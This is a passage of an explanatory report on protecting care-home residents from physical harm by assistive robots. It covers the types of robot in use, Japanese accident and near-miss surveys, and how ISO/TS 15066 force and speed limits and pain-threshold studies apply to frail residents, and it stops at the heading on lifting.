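# Safety of assistive robots in care homes: protecting residents from physical harm

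## Care-home residents and the robots that assist them

An assistive robot helps a person with everyday tasks such as fetching, carrying, moving or feeding. Care homes have been trying out these robots for more than a decade, mostly because they cannot find enough workers. Japan has gone furthest. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026), an account of research by the health economist Karen Eggleston and three co-authors, reports that 30% of Japan's population was 65 or older in 2025 and that the central government has funded subsidies for care robots since 2015. The researchers found that nursing homes did not cut staff when they adopted robots. Adoption was associated with a 28% rise in the number of care workers, all of it among people on flexible contracts. A robot in a care home therefore normally works where somebody can step in, though at night that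 may be one person for a whole floor.

### Who the residents are, and what can injure them

People move into a care home when they can no longer wash, dress, eat, move about or take their medicines safely without daily help. Nursing homes also employ nurses, and long-stay mental health facilities house people with severe and lasting mental illness, many of them well below retirement age. "Resident" here covers all of these people. They vary widely, but most are easier to injure than the healthy adults on whom engineers usually first test robots.

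Frailty is the most general reason that care-home residents are easily harmed. Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, describe it as a loss of resilience through the adverse effects of ageing, with physical, emotional and cognitive sides. A frail person has little strength or reserve, so a shove that makes a forty-year-old take one step back can put an eighty-five-year-old on the floor with a broken hip, and she may lose the ability to walk during the weeks in bed that follow. Older people in workshops run by Higgins and colleagues said that anxiety about falling made them less active, which in turn made them more afraid of falling.

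Dementia can make otherwise safe situations dangerous. It is a group of brain disorders that gradually impair memory, judgement and the ability to carry out ordinary activities. A resident with dementia may not understand what a robot moving along the corridor is. He may grab its arm, sit on it, or quickly forget that the cup it brought him is hot. He may drink something unsafe because it came in a glass. If he is hurt, he may be unable to tell anyone, and a carer may not find the injury until hours later.

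Residents with poor sight can trip over a low, dark robot. A tremor or a weak grip makes it risky to take an object from a robot's gripper, especially a full cup. Medication can add risks that are not visible. Blood thinners can turn a minor blow to the head into a serious bleed, and sedatives and some blood-pressure drugs make people dizzy when they stand up. Some mental illnesses also create risks. Everyday objects such as scissors or a stock of saved tablets are a serious hazard in the room of a resident who is thinking of self-harm, and a resident with paranoid beliefs may mistake an approaching robot for an attacker.

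Many residents live with several of these risk factors at once. An ordinary case is a half-blind man on blood thinners who gets up too quickly because a robot has come through the door.

### Five kinds of robot

News reports tend to use the term "care robot" for very different machines, so it helps to distinguish them by stage of use and by who controls them. A robot may be in routine use in a care home, in a time-limited pilot with real residents, or in a laboratory demonstration with engineers, volunteers or mannequins. An autonomous robot's software determines its movements using sensor data, while a person steers a remotely operated robot. Viewers can rarely tell the two apart from a video clip.

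**Monitoring** is the most widespread use. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that in 2017, the year of Eggleston's survey data, 26% of Japanese nursing homes used some kind of robot and 14.9% used monitoring devices, which detect when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Most of these devices are stationary, but at the Banqiao Veterans Home in Taiwan an autonomous robot patrols at night and checks vital signs and bed exits with contact-free sensors. The home has more than 800 beds, and its residents are over 83 years old on average.

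By day, the same machine handles **carrying and delivery**, taking nappies and medical consumables to the nursing stations. The home estimates that it replaces about 250 minutes of work a day, according to Sigma Robotics, which installed it. This use is routine and the technology is mature. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots across all industries in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The Banqiao robot delivers to staff, so a nurse still decides what reaches a resident.

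Australia's largest deployment of robots for **companionship** uses Abi, a humanoid robot. HelloCare's *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots signals new era* (2026) reported that 22 Abi robots work full-time in the homes of mecwacare, a provider in Victoria with more than 1,500 residents. Other companion robots are still in pilots. Navel, a 72-centimetre talking robot with large expressive eyes, has been on trial in two German care homes since late 2023. It cannot move around by itself, and a member of staff starts and accompanies every session. IFR's *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026) records that residents mostly enjoyed it, but that it often took up staff time instead of saving it.

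A robot that **fetches with an arm** brings itself and its cargo right up to the resident. The best-documented care-home example is Lio, from the Swiss company F&P Robotics. It has a wheeled base that drives at up to one metre per second and a padded arm that can lift three to five kilograms and pick things up from the floor. *Lio* (Mišeikis, Caroni and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the robot's makers, describes it as working autonomously every day in several health care facilities and as meeting ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. The makers considered residents' safety in the design. For example, they decided against a touch screen on the low front of the base because a person bending down to reach it might fall. These are the makers' own descriptions, but an Austrian university also studied the robot for 22 months in two care facilities, one in Germany and one in Switzerland,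 according to FHV's *Robots in elderly care* (2023).

There is less evidence on newer robots that fetch objects. Stretch 4, which went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000, is a slim wheeled robot whose telescoping gripper can retrieve a water bottle and hold it out so that a person can drink through a straw. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, visited a New Hampshire couple who have one in their flat as part of a university pilot. It mainly reminds the husband, who has dementia, to eat, drink, wash and exercise. When the university showed a robot bringing someone a drink, an engineer was operating it. In a nursing home in Shenzhen, a wheeled humanoid called X Square 0755 delivers necessities, folds clothes and tidies tables in residents' rooms, according to Li, Chen and Yu (2026) in *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, an article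 in the state-owned Global Times. The article does not report error rates or how much of this work the robot does without a human operator. The International Federation of Robotics notes that most current humanoid applications are specialised and that they often need remote operation.

Robots for **lifting and transfer** either help a carer move a resident or do the lifting themselves. Transfer aids, some of which the carer wears, take part of the load when staff move a resident from bed to wheelchair, and the carer stays in control throughout. They are in routine use in Japan, where 7.7% of nursing homes had them in 2017. Robots that do the lifting themselves are much further from routine use. RIBA, from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, can lift a patient of up to 80 kilograms, but by remote control. AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University, has rolled a man onto his side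 in a demonstration, as The Global Filipino Magazine's *Can robots fill the caregiver gap* reported. Engineers in a Tokyo laboratory had a humanoid lift a mannequin from a bed hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results, according to QOSHE's *Even in Japan, robots are a long way from being fully‑fledged carers* (2026).

Estimates of how common care robots are depend heavily on which machines they count. In Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a survey of Japanese care providers of every kind in autumn 2025, 18.6% had introduced care robots and another 8.9% had done so in part. Only 16.9% of providers replied, and those with robots were probably more likely to do so. Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert write in *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, published in April 2026, that assistive robots in nursing are mainly in development and pilot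 projects. The two sources are compatible because the Japanese category includes bed sensors and wearable lifting aids. The second is the better guide to robots that hand drinks to frail people. Friese and colleagues tested such a robot with 30 nurses in a Berlin laboratory. The nurses liked it, but they also took turns playing the care recipient, so the trial could not show how the robot performs when the person taking the cup has weak or shaking hands.

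### Hazard, harm and three ways to cause it

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot cup or a blade. Harm is injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a robot that brushes against sleeves every day may carry less risk than one that knocks somebody over once a year. A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not, such as a cup tipping and spilling tea onto an empty chair.

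*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) distinguishes physical safety, the prevention of harm through physical contact, from psychological safety, the avoidance of psychological harm such as stress and discomfort. In a care home, fright can also cause physical harm, because a startled resident with poor balance can step back or twist round and fall without the robot touching them. During fieldwork for *Pet-Robot or Appliance* (Marchetti, Grimme and colleagues, 2022), the researchers learned that one care home had tried a Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, and that its black, featureless body and unpredictable movements had scared residents. They then built a floor robot that looked like a toy cat and tried it with 30 residents with dementia, who played with it or tolerated it. The prototype did no cleaning, but the contrast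 suggests that a robot's appearance and way of moving should be counted among its physical hazards.

A robot can bring a resident to physical harm by three routes.

- **The robot's body.** A delivery robot comes round a corner and clips a man's walking frame, and he goes down with it. A humanoid that trips can do worse, because it may land on someone who is unable to get out of the way.
- **The object it delivers.** The robot drives and grips faultlessly, and hands a woman with a tremor a brimming cup of scalding tea. Or it brings scissors to a resident who asked for them politely and means to cut himself.
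- **The task it fails to do.** A resident asks for her inhaler, and the robot comes to a halt behind a laundry trolley without alerting anyone. A monitor that misses a fall does damage in the same way, because staff who rely on it have stopped looking in.

Padding, low speed and collision sensors make up most of the safety features that Lio's makers list. These reduce the risk of injury from the robot's body but do almost nothing to prevent injury from the scissors it delivers. Requiring the robot to stop or refuse whenever there is doubt helps prevent harmful deliveries but makes missed ones more likely. Zhong and Schmiedel's definition of physical safety emphasizes contact, so it doesn't cover harm from failing to deliver the inhaler.

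### What residents, relatives and staff worry about

Zhong and Schmiedel held interviews and focus groups in a nursing home with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would find residents and walk them to therapy. Every group feared that a resident would fall on the way because of sudden weakness, something on the floor or a collision. Therapists and caregivers let people lean on them during such walks, and one therapist wanted the robot to hold a resident who suddenly feels dizzy, which a light companion robot could not do. Participants also wanted the robot to match the resident's pace and to call staff when something goes wrong. Residents wanted a robot overtaking them in the corridor to pass on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal.

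Higgins and colleagues heard similar things in seven workshops around the United Kingdom in 2022, with 61 recorded participants, including older people, carers and health professionals. Few of the older people lived in care homes, so their answers apply only partly to care-home residents. They assumed that any technology will sometimes break down, and asked that it "fail safely", for instance by calling for help. They named robots as trip hazards, and wanted machines that are unobtrusive yet easy to spot. They also thought a robot should check that a person has taken her medicine, because a reminder alone may have no effect.

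Caregivers' worries depend on what the robot does. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used rating scales and open questions to survey 298 caregivers online in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Ratings were favourable overall. Respondents expected less of the bed-transfer robot than of the delivery and vital-signs robots, though the differences were small. One wrote of the bed-transfer robot, "I would only be afraid of it hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning." With delivery robots, respondents feared late or misdelivered medicines. Respondents in all three countries doubted that robots belong in psychiatric care, where a patient may not understand what the machine is and may come to harm through fear or by accident. Most of these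 concerns are about what might happen, since the caregivers were judging descriptions and the residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study had seen only a demonstration, but the people who raised them know the care setting and the patients.

Residents and staff do not always want the same protection. Some residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study preferred to walk back from therapy without the robot, one of them to avoid burdening it. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger, that accidents happen and that staff then cannot find the person. The caregiver held that safety comes before autonomy in such cases.

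## Accidents and near misses on record

Residents' and caregivers' fears about robots are mostly predictions, and there are few records to check them against. Some records come from Japan, where the health ministry funded a survey of care facilities that use robots and has since published a casebook of accidents and near misses with care equipment. None of the cases in the survey report, its companion guide or the 2025 casebook involves a robot that fetches things or drives itself. This is weak evidence of how safe such robots are, because the survey hardly covered them.

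### The 2021 survey

Mitsubishi Research Institute (2021), a Tokyo consultancy, published the survey as *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業* ("research project on the safe use of care robots"). In autumn 2020 it wrote to all 1,517 facilities known from subsidy and similar records to use care robots, and received 639 valid replies, just over half of them from special nursing homes. It also wrote to 69 makers, and 23 replied.

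Over the previous year, 29 facilities (4.5%) had an accident with a care robot in which somebody needed medical attention, and 89 (13.9%) had a near miss. Those that gave numbers reported about 72 accidents and 370 near misses in total. The medians were one accident and two near misses per affected facility, but the means were 2.9 and 4.9, so a few facilities account for much of the total.

The accidents include grazes, according to the companion guide, *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021). A near miss was any event that did not involve a doctor's visit but could have led to an accident, so the category includes actual falls as well as false and missed alarms.

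"Care robot" is the more misleading term, because it has its broad Japanese meaning here. The institute's official list covers 13 kinds of device in six fields, including bed sensors, lifting aids, motorised walking frames, movable toilets and small talking robots. None of the descriptions in the guide mentions a machine that brings an object to a resident. The institute points out that many of these devices stay where staff put them, which helps to explain the low numbers. It also says that most of the near misses it collected came from monitoring devices in facilities.

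The guide's 27 example cases have the same mix, with seven involving monitors, six transfer aids and five toileting aids. The cases closest to an accident with a free-moving robot both involve talking robots. A resident picked one up and carried it off, and a resident dropped another, narrowly missing their own feet. Later figures may be even harder to apply to mobile robots, because from April 2025 the health ministry replaced "care robots" with "care technology" as the name of its priority list, which now has 16 items in nine fields.

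The 4.5% is a share of facilities, most of whose devices were probably not mobile. The report gives no hours of operation, so the risk per use can't be calculated, and there is no comparison group of homes without robots. The figure also does not show that the devices caused the accidents. In one of the guide's cases, the monitor raised the alarm and the carer arrived to find the resident already on the floor. Falls that a monitor helped to prevent are not counted.

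An injury-free pilot would be only weak evidence that a robot is safe. If a robot makes *n* deliveries without injuring anyone, and the deliveries are independent, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After a thousand deliveries without injury, the rate could therefore still be as high as about three per thousand, which would mean about 22 injuries a year in a home with 20 deliveries a day.

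### Why things went wrong

The worst injury reported in the institute's follow-up interviews with six facilities was a fracture. About two weeks after one home introduced a monitor, staff who were still unsure of its buttons failed to get it working. They noticed too late, and the resident fell and broke a bone. The home also concluded that it had put the device in the wrong room, because staff would have to run there after each alarm. Inexperience, a confusing control and a bad location all contributed. Most of the other cases also had several causes, but it is useful to separate four kinds because they call for different remedies.

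**Product failure** seems rare in these sources, partly because of how officials compile them. The health ministry's *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), a casebook of 11 incidents with care equipment, in principle leaves out events that the product itself caused. The interviews did reveal some faults. Sensors sometimes lost sensitivity. Camera images arrived late, so a resident who appeared to be in bed was already walking or had fallen. Staff found a screw missing from a transfer aid and now tighten the screws whenever they charge it. More serious faults may exist among ordinary equipment. The ministry's running list of serious product accidents includes a care bed whose raised back suddenly dropped in February 2021, injuring a user in their eighties. Investigators had not yet established whether the bed was at fault.

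In a 2012 report, the Association for Technical Aids, a Japanese foundation for assistive equipment, estimated that misuse, carelessness or a poor fit between the user, the equipment and the surroundings caused about 60% of serious product accidents. The remaining 40% or so could include accidents caused by faulty products and those that were never explained.

**Misuse** is much easier to find. Staff switch a sensor off while they help a resident and forget to switch it back on. The volume button on a carer's phone gets pressed in a trouser pocket, and nobody hears the alarm for a resident who has fallen beside the bed. Design faults contribute to many of these errors. Staff at one facility said their monitor had no timer to switch it back on, so remembering was the only safeguard. A monitor that resumed by itself would prevent this error however tired the staff were. The ministry's casebook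 lists an indistinct on/off display among the likely reasons a bed-exit mat stayed disconnected from the nurse call. The guide also warns facilities against ending their analysis at "carelessness".

**Overreliance on a sensor** can lead staff to assume that a resident is safe because no alert has sounded. In the guide's first case, a monitor had lost power and staff did not notice, because they checked only for alerts and never whether the device was running. At another facility, the monitor was working but was set to delay the bed-exit alert by about five minutes, and the carer arrived to find the resident standing. The health ministry's accident-prevention guideline (2025) tells care facilities to treat technology as a tool and not to depend on it entirely.

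There is also pressure to use fewer staff. In 2021 Japan relaxed the staffing condition for a night-care bonus from 0.9 to 0.6 of an extra worker for homes that use monitors throughout and meet other safety requirements. The guide notes the same trade-off with bathing aids, because if one carer can do the work of two, only one person is left to check that the resident's hand is clear of the seat.

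**Mismatch between device and person** covers cases in which a device works as intended but does not suit the resident or the room. A tall resident's feet stuck out from a transfer aid and struck a door frame as a carer pushed it. A resident with dementia removed a body-worn sensor, and others have thrown theirs away or flushed them down the toilet. One home switched to lower beds, found that its transfer aid no longer fitted underneath, and tried to use it anyway. Homes have to recheck the match because residents change. The guide describes one who grew more agitated and eventually pulled out and broke the monitor's cable.

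A robot that fetches items could fail in all of these ways. The most likely parallel to the switched-off monitor is that staff pause a robot in a corridor and forget about it while a resident waits for the inhaler she asked for.

### Ordinary accidents for comparison

Later counts cover care equipment in general. The Association for Technical Aids collected 456 accident and near-miss reports through Japan's prefectures between April 2023 and March 2025, 389 of them from facilities. One person died and 116 were seriously hurt. Wheelchairs accounted for 160 reports, often because somebody had stood up without setting the brakes. Another 40 concerned systems that detect when a resident gets up or wanders off. Typically, the system missed a resident getting out of bed, or staff had left a switch off.

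The association separately tallied accidents already published by government bodies over the same two years, in *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報*. These 75 cases were far more severe and included 33 deaths, but only eight of the cases happened in facilities. Electric scooters were involved in 22, electric beds and their fittings in 20, and stair-climbing machines in six. Neither count has a category for robots, but both have an "other" equipment category that could include them.

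Most accidents in care involve no unusual equipment. Care services reported 728 accidents to Miyazaki city in the fiscal year starting April 2023. Falls made up 42% of these and medication errors, including missed doses, 27%. Kitakyushu and Kawaguchi have published figures for the year starting April 2025. The Miyazaki and Kitakyushu rows below cover only residential care, while the Kawaguchi row also includes some services for people at home.

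| City | Reports | Falls | Falls from a height, such as a bed | Medication errors | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyazaki, 2023 | 548 | 41.6% | 10.4% | 26.5% | 4.0% |
| Kitakyushu, 2025 | 2,022 | 54.8% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 1.5% |
| Kawaguchi, 2025 | 1,056 | 55.6% | 5.1% | 6.3% | not listed |

Miyazaki's contact figure also includes pressure and friction injuries. Kawaguchi's reports included 555 fractures and 61 deaths.

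Given these base rates, a mobile robot's effect on the number of falls could easily outweigh the harm it does by bumping into people. Falls may rise if the robot startles residents or blocks their way, or drop if it saves them from getting up for a glass of water. A robot that carries medicines could also contribute to medication errors, the second-largest named category in Miyazaki and Kitakyushu. In a rarer category, Kitakyushu's homes reported 14 cases of residents eating something that was not food. A robot could add to this hazard by delivering soap or a battery to somebody with dementia.

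Second, falls are so common that some will happen near a robot by coincidence. A home that counts only the falls near its robot will blame it for accidents it did not cause and miss those it caused indirectly, for example by keeping a carer busy elsewhere. Separating these effects would require a comparison with similar wards or with the period before the robot arrived, and the comparison would need to include many residents.

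The city figures also depend on each city's reporting rules. Miyazaki used to require reports of medication errors whether or not a doctor saw the resident. It no longer requires reports of errors that need no treatment, or of some other events, and expects about a third fewer reports as a result. Such differences may explain part of the gap between Miyazaki's medication figures and those of the other two cities.

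### Events that go unreported

Some near misses go unreported. One facility told Mitsubishi Research Institute that its transfer aid sometimes knocks against the toilet door or a wheelchair, but that such small bumps don't count as near misses. They probably should count when the resident is frail and has thin skin. Staff who expect a reprimand also tend to avoid reporting, according to the health ministry's guideline.

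The survey's figures suggest that facilities detect more near misses when they look for them. Of the 195 facilities with a committee on the safe use of robots and similar devices, 47 (24%) reported a near miss in the past year, compared with 42 (9%) of the other 444. Committees may be more common where there are more devices or where something has already gone wrong, but better detection is at least as plausible an explanation. The guide cites Heinrich's law, a rule of thumb from industrial safety that sets 300 near misses against 29 minor accidents and one serious one, or about ten near misses per accident. The survey's totals give about five per accident. The definitions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the lower ratio also suggests that some near misses go undetected.

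In the survey, 84% of facilities had no manual for accidents or near misses with robots and related devices, and about 41% had not examined the risks before introducing them. Only 7.7% said that they passed near misses on to the maker, but 46.9% left the whole item blank, and some of those may have had nothing to pass on. Among facilities that ticked at least one option, the share was about 14%. Only 10 of the 23 makers had ever heard from a facility about an accident or near miss with the device in question, and only six gave facilities information about relevant near misses. A home can therefore run into a problem that another home has already solved.

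Japan requires care facilities to report accidents depending on how badly someone is hurt. Under Miyazaki's reporting rules, facilities must tell the city about a death within five days and about an injury that needs a doctor's treatment within two weeks, whatever equipment was involved. An event that harms nobody stays in the facility's own files unless the facility decides otherwise. Serious accidents with consumer products are reported through a separate national system, and the Consumer Affairs Agency publishes the cases. It is uncertain whether that system would cover an accident with a robot sold only to care homes.

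Near misses with care equipment are added to the national collection only if someone voluntarily reports them. The Association for Technical Aids had compiled 434 cases by July 2026, when it was still writing to the prefectures asking for help gathering reports.

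## Injury by contact, falls and lifting

Engineers judge small bumps from a robot that moves by itself more strictly than care staff may judge those from a transfer aid. They estimate how hard the robot would press on a person and compare the result with limits based mostly on pain experiments. The method suits factory workers better than care-home residents, because the volunteers in those experiments were healthy and a resident's worst injury may come from hitting the floor.

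### Impact and squeeze

A robot arm that hits a man's shoulder and knocks it back makes transient contact, a brief impact in which the struck body part can move away. If the arm pins his hand against a bed rail, the contact is quasi-static, a sustained squeeze that the hand cannot escape. One type of contact often turns into the other. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a short impact that depends on the masses and speeds, followed by a phase in which the robot either pushes the person along or crushes the trapped part.

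ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets separate limits for transient and quasi-static contact. Transient contact lasts less than half a second, and the permitted force is at least twice the quasi-static limit because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) copied these limits unchanged into its main standard for industrial robot systems.

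Some contacts fit neither category. If a robot hits a hand lying on a table and pulls back after a tenth of a second, the contact seems quasi-static because the hand could not move away, but transient because it was short. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, traced this conflict to inconsistent definitions within the specification. They tested different readings on four commercial robots and concluded that people may be applying the specification incorrectly. The problem matters in care homes because residents spend much of the day in beds, armchairs and wheelchairs, with a firm surface behind the head, back and thighs.

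### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's software can set the robot's speed before a collision, but not the force of the impact. ISO/TS 15066 relates the two with a simple model that treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses and the soft tissue between them as a spring. Zanella and colleagues derive the relation as follows.

1. A robot with effective mass *m* moves at speed *v* towards a body part with effective mass *M*, which is at rest. The effective mass is the share of the robot or the body that takes part in the collision.
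2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *mv*/(*m* + *M*).
3. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where μ = *mM*/(*m* + *M*) is called the reduced mass. The model assumes that all of this energy is now in the compressed tissue.
4. A spring with stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores energy of *F*²/(2*k*).
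5. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed: *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

If both the robot and the person are moving, *v* is their relative speed.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for 12 body regions. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre) and the effective mass is 40 kilograms. Let the robot have an effective mass of 4 kilograms. Under the specification's rule of thumb, which adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts, that could be an arm with 6 kilograms of moving parts carrying a one-kilogram bottle. Then:

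μ = (4 × 40)/(4 + 40) = 3.64 kg

*v* = 140/√(3.64 × 25,000) = 0.46 m/s

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit. As an illustration, if a designer halved the limit to 70 newtons to protect a frail resident, the permitted speed would also halve, to 0.23 metres per second. Nobody has established that half the limit is right for a frail person, and the true figure may be lower or differ between body parts.

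The next table applies the same formula to other body parts, again with a 4-kilogram robot. The last column assumes that the body part cannot move, which means treating its mass as infinite. Zanella and colleagues recommend this assumption wherever somebody could get trapped.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed if free to move | Speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
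| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.23 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.46 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.71 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.27 m/s | 0.27 m/s |

Trapping makes the largest difference for the hand, which is light and normally moves out of the way. An engineer who treats a trapped hand as free would let this robot move almost three times too fast. In the table, trapping hardly changes the speed limit for the chest, but a designer who expects only transient contact may double the force limit, which gives 0.93 metres per second. A resident leaning against a backrest is not free to move, so the speed should be 0.44 metres per second.

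Heavy robots have to move much more slowly. For impacts to the lower leg, the specification uses a standing person's whole weight, because the leg cannot swing back while the person is standing on it. If a 150-kilogram robot such as AIREC hits a shin with its full weight, the formula permits a speed of about 0.08 metres per second, without the doubling for transient contact. A robot driving at one metre per second, as Lio can, would have to lose most of its speed before touching anyone's leg to get anywhere near that figure.

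The risk of injury also depends on the contact area. The tabulated forces assume an area of up to one square centimetre, and Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot whose padding spreads the load over twice the area could move twice as fast for the same pressure. A gripper edge or a held object concentrates the load, so the robot would have to move more slowly to keep the pressure the same. The specification covers only blunt contact and requires designers to avoid sharp contact in all cases, so a robot may not carry scissors point first towards a resident at any speed.

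The formula also relies on an uncertain estimate of the robot's effective mass. According to Zanella and colleagues, the rule of thumb for this mass is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it can give too low a value, which makes the calculated speed too high. Even if every input were correct, the result would depend on whose body was used to set the force limit.

### Pain thresholds and frail bodies

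Many of the limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. They used pain as a substitute for injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, explain that accurate data on mild injuries do not exist and would be ethically difficult to collect. The limits therefore rest on the assumption that a contact too light to hurt is also too light to injure.

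Park and colleagues measured the pain thresholds of 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 at 15 body sites. A machine pressed a blunt contactor of about two square centimetres into the skin at one millimetre per second, and each man stopped it when the pressure became painful. The mean threshold ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. A dermatologist then examined 4,050 photographs of the skin and found no severe damage, mostly dents and redness that disappeared within hours, so these men felt pain before injury.

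Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 sites on the bodies of 40 men aged 20 to 29 and recorded the force at which pain began and the force at which it became unbearable. At 28 of the sites, three quarters of the men felt pain at a force below the ISO limit. Three quarters felt pain at 50 newtons or less on the breastbone and at 33 or less on the chest muscle, though the limit for both is 140. The men could bear far more force than this and very few bruised, so the researchers suggested basing limits on bearable pain to let robots work faster. This may be reasonable for consenting workers, but it would be a bad basis for limits in care homes, because the existing limit already allows a push that would hurt most healthy men in their twenties.

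These experiments used slow pressure. To test impacts, Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum of about 13 kilograms into the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32, at speeds rising from 0.8 to 2 metres per second. Three quarters of the men felt pain in the thigh by 311 newtons with a rounded metal surface, and by 255 newtons with a narrower wedge. The ISO limit for transient contact with the thigh is 440 newtons, double the quasi-static limit, which may be too generous even for young men.

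The three Korean experiments included no women and nobody over 50, and all excluded people with chronic illnesses. Care-home residents are mostly old, mostly female and almost all chronically ill. In *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (2021), a review of machines that move or support patients, Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues warn that the ISO limits might suit a physiotherapist standing nearby but do not apply to children, elderly people or patients.

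A simple reduction factor may not solve the problem, because pain can be a less reliable sign of injury in old age. In Park's experiment, the men under 30 felt pain at lower pressures than the older men at every site, by as much as a third on the neck. It is uncertain whether this trend continues past 50. If it does, an 85-year-old may need more pressure than a 25-year-old to feel pain, even though less pressure would injure her skin and bones. Bessler and colleagues list reduced sensation, poor blood flow and low bone density among the characteristics that make patients easier to injure. For someone with all three, a limit based on pain could permit contact that breaks her skin without her feeling it.

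Researchers have studied bone injuries in older people more than pain. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023) note in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* that most impact experiments in the literature used the bodies of older adults who had died, and that women lose bone faster than men as they age. However, the impact experiments have wide margins of error and mainly show when something breaks. A dead body does not bruise as a living one does, and it cannot show how long a wound takes to heal.

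The ISO model covers only force along the direction of impact, but a robot arm that slides along a resident's forearm also drags the skin sideways. Bessler and colleagues report that this shear tends to cause abrasions where the outer layer of the skin is thin, and that slightly damp skin has more friction than dry skin. A slow robot arm that brushes against a resident after her bath could therefore comply with every force limit and still cause an open wound.

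### Contacts that cause falls

The force that makes a person lose her balance can be well below the force that hurts her. Suppose a 50-kilogram woman is standing still, with her weight acting 10 centimetres in front of the backs of her heels. A steady push on her chest, 1.1 metres above the floor, tips her backwards once the push multiplied by 1.1 metres exceeds her weight multiplied by 0.1 metres. She weighs about 490 newtons, so a push of about 45 newtons is enough unless she steps back or leans into it. This rough estimate is about a third of the ISO limit for the chest and slightly less than the force at which most of Han's volunteers had begun to feel pain on the breastbone.

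A brief knock would need a higher force to unbalance someone, because its effect depends on how much momentum it transfers. Healthy adults usually regain their balance with a quick step. Bessler and colleagues point out that patients who wear leg exoskeletons already walk with difficulty and have a limited ability to recover their balance. The same is probably true of many residents who use walking frames.

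In Han's experiment, a pendulum hit young men on the thighs while they stood holding on to a support so that they would not fall. A care home therefore can't use the resulting pain thresholds to decide how hard a robot may bump into a resident who is standing with nothing to hold on to.

Hamad and colleagues describe crash tests in which other researchers used dummies to represent pedestrians hit by service robots and small personal vehicles. Above a certain speed, the tests indicated multiple serious injuries from the collision itself. The analysis also predicted severe head injuries when the person then fell. A head that drops freely from 1.5 metres hits the floor at more than five metres per second, over ten times the speed in the chest example. People who crumple or catch themselves land more gently, but a safety assessment that covers only the collision leaves out what may be the most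 harmful part of the accident.

Fright alone can make a resident fall. Hamad and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers varied a robot's speed and its distance from people, and unexpected movements by the robot made people jerk involuntarily. The participants got used to the robot quickly, but one of the groups was rather young. A resident with dementia who does not remember the robot from the day before may be startled by it again each day.

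A robot can make somebody fall simply by being in the way, as the older people in Higgins and colleagues' workshops feared. Even a resident with good eyesight may not see a low base over a walking frame or a tray. An arm that reaches beyond the base is an obstacle at a height where people don't expect one. A robot parked along a corridor wall may keep a resident from reaching the handrail where she needs it. Charging cables, dropped objects and spilled drinks are also hazards, and the objects and spills can remain after the robot has driven away.

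Stopping doesn't remove these hazards, and a robot that stops in a doorway can create them. The contact formula uses relative speed, so a resident who walks into a parked robot at 0.6 metres per second exceeds the 0.46 permitted in the chest example. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" if a person runs into it. In a care home, part of the answer is to choose carefully where the robot waits and to make it easy to see.

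### Lifting a person

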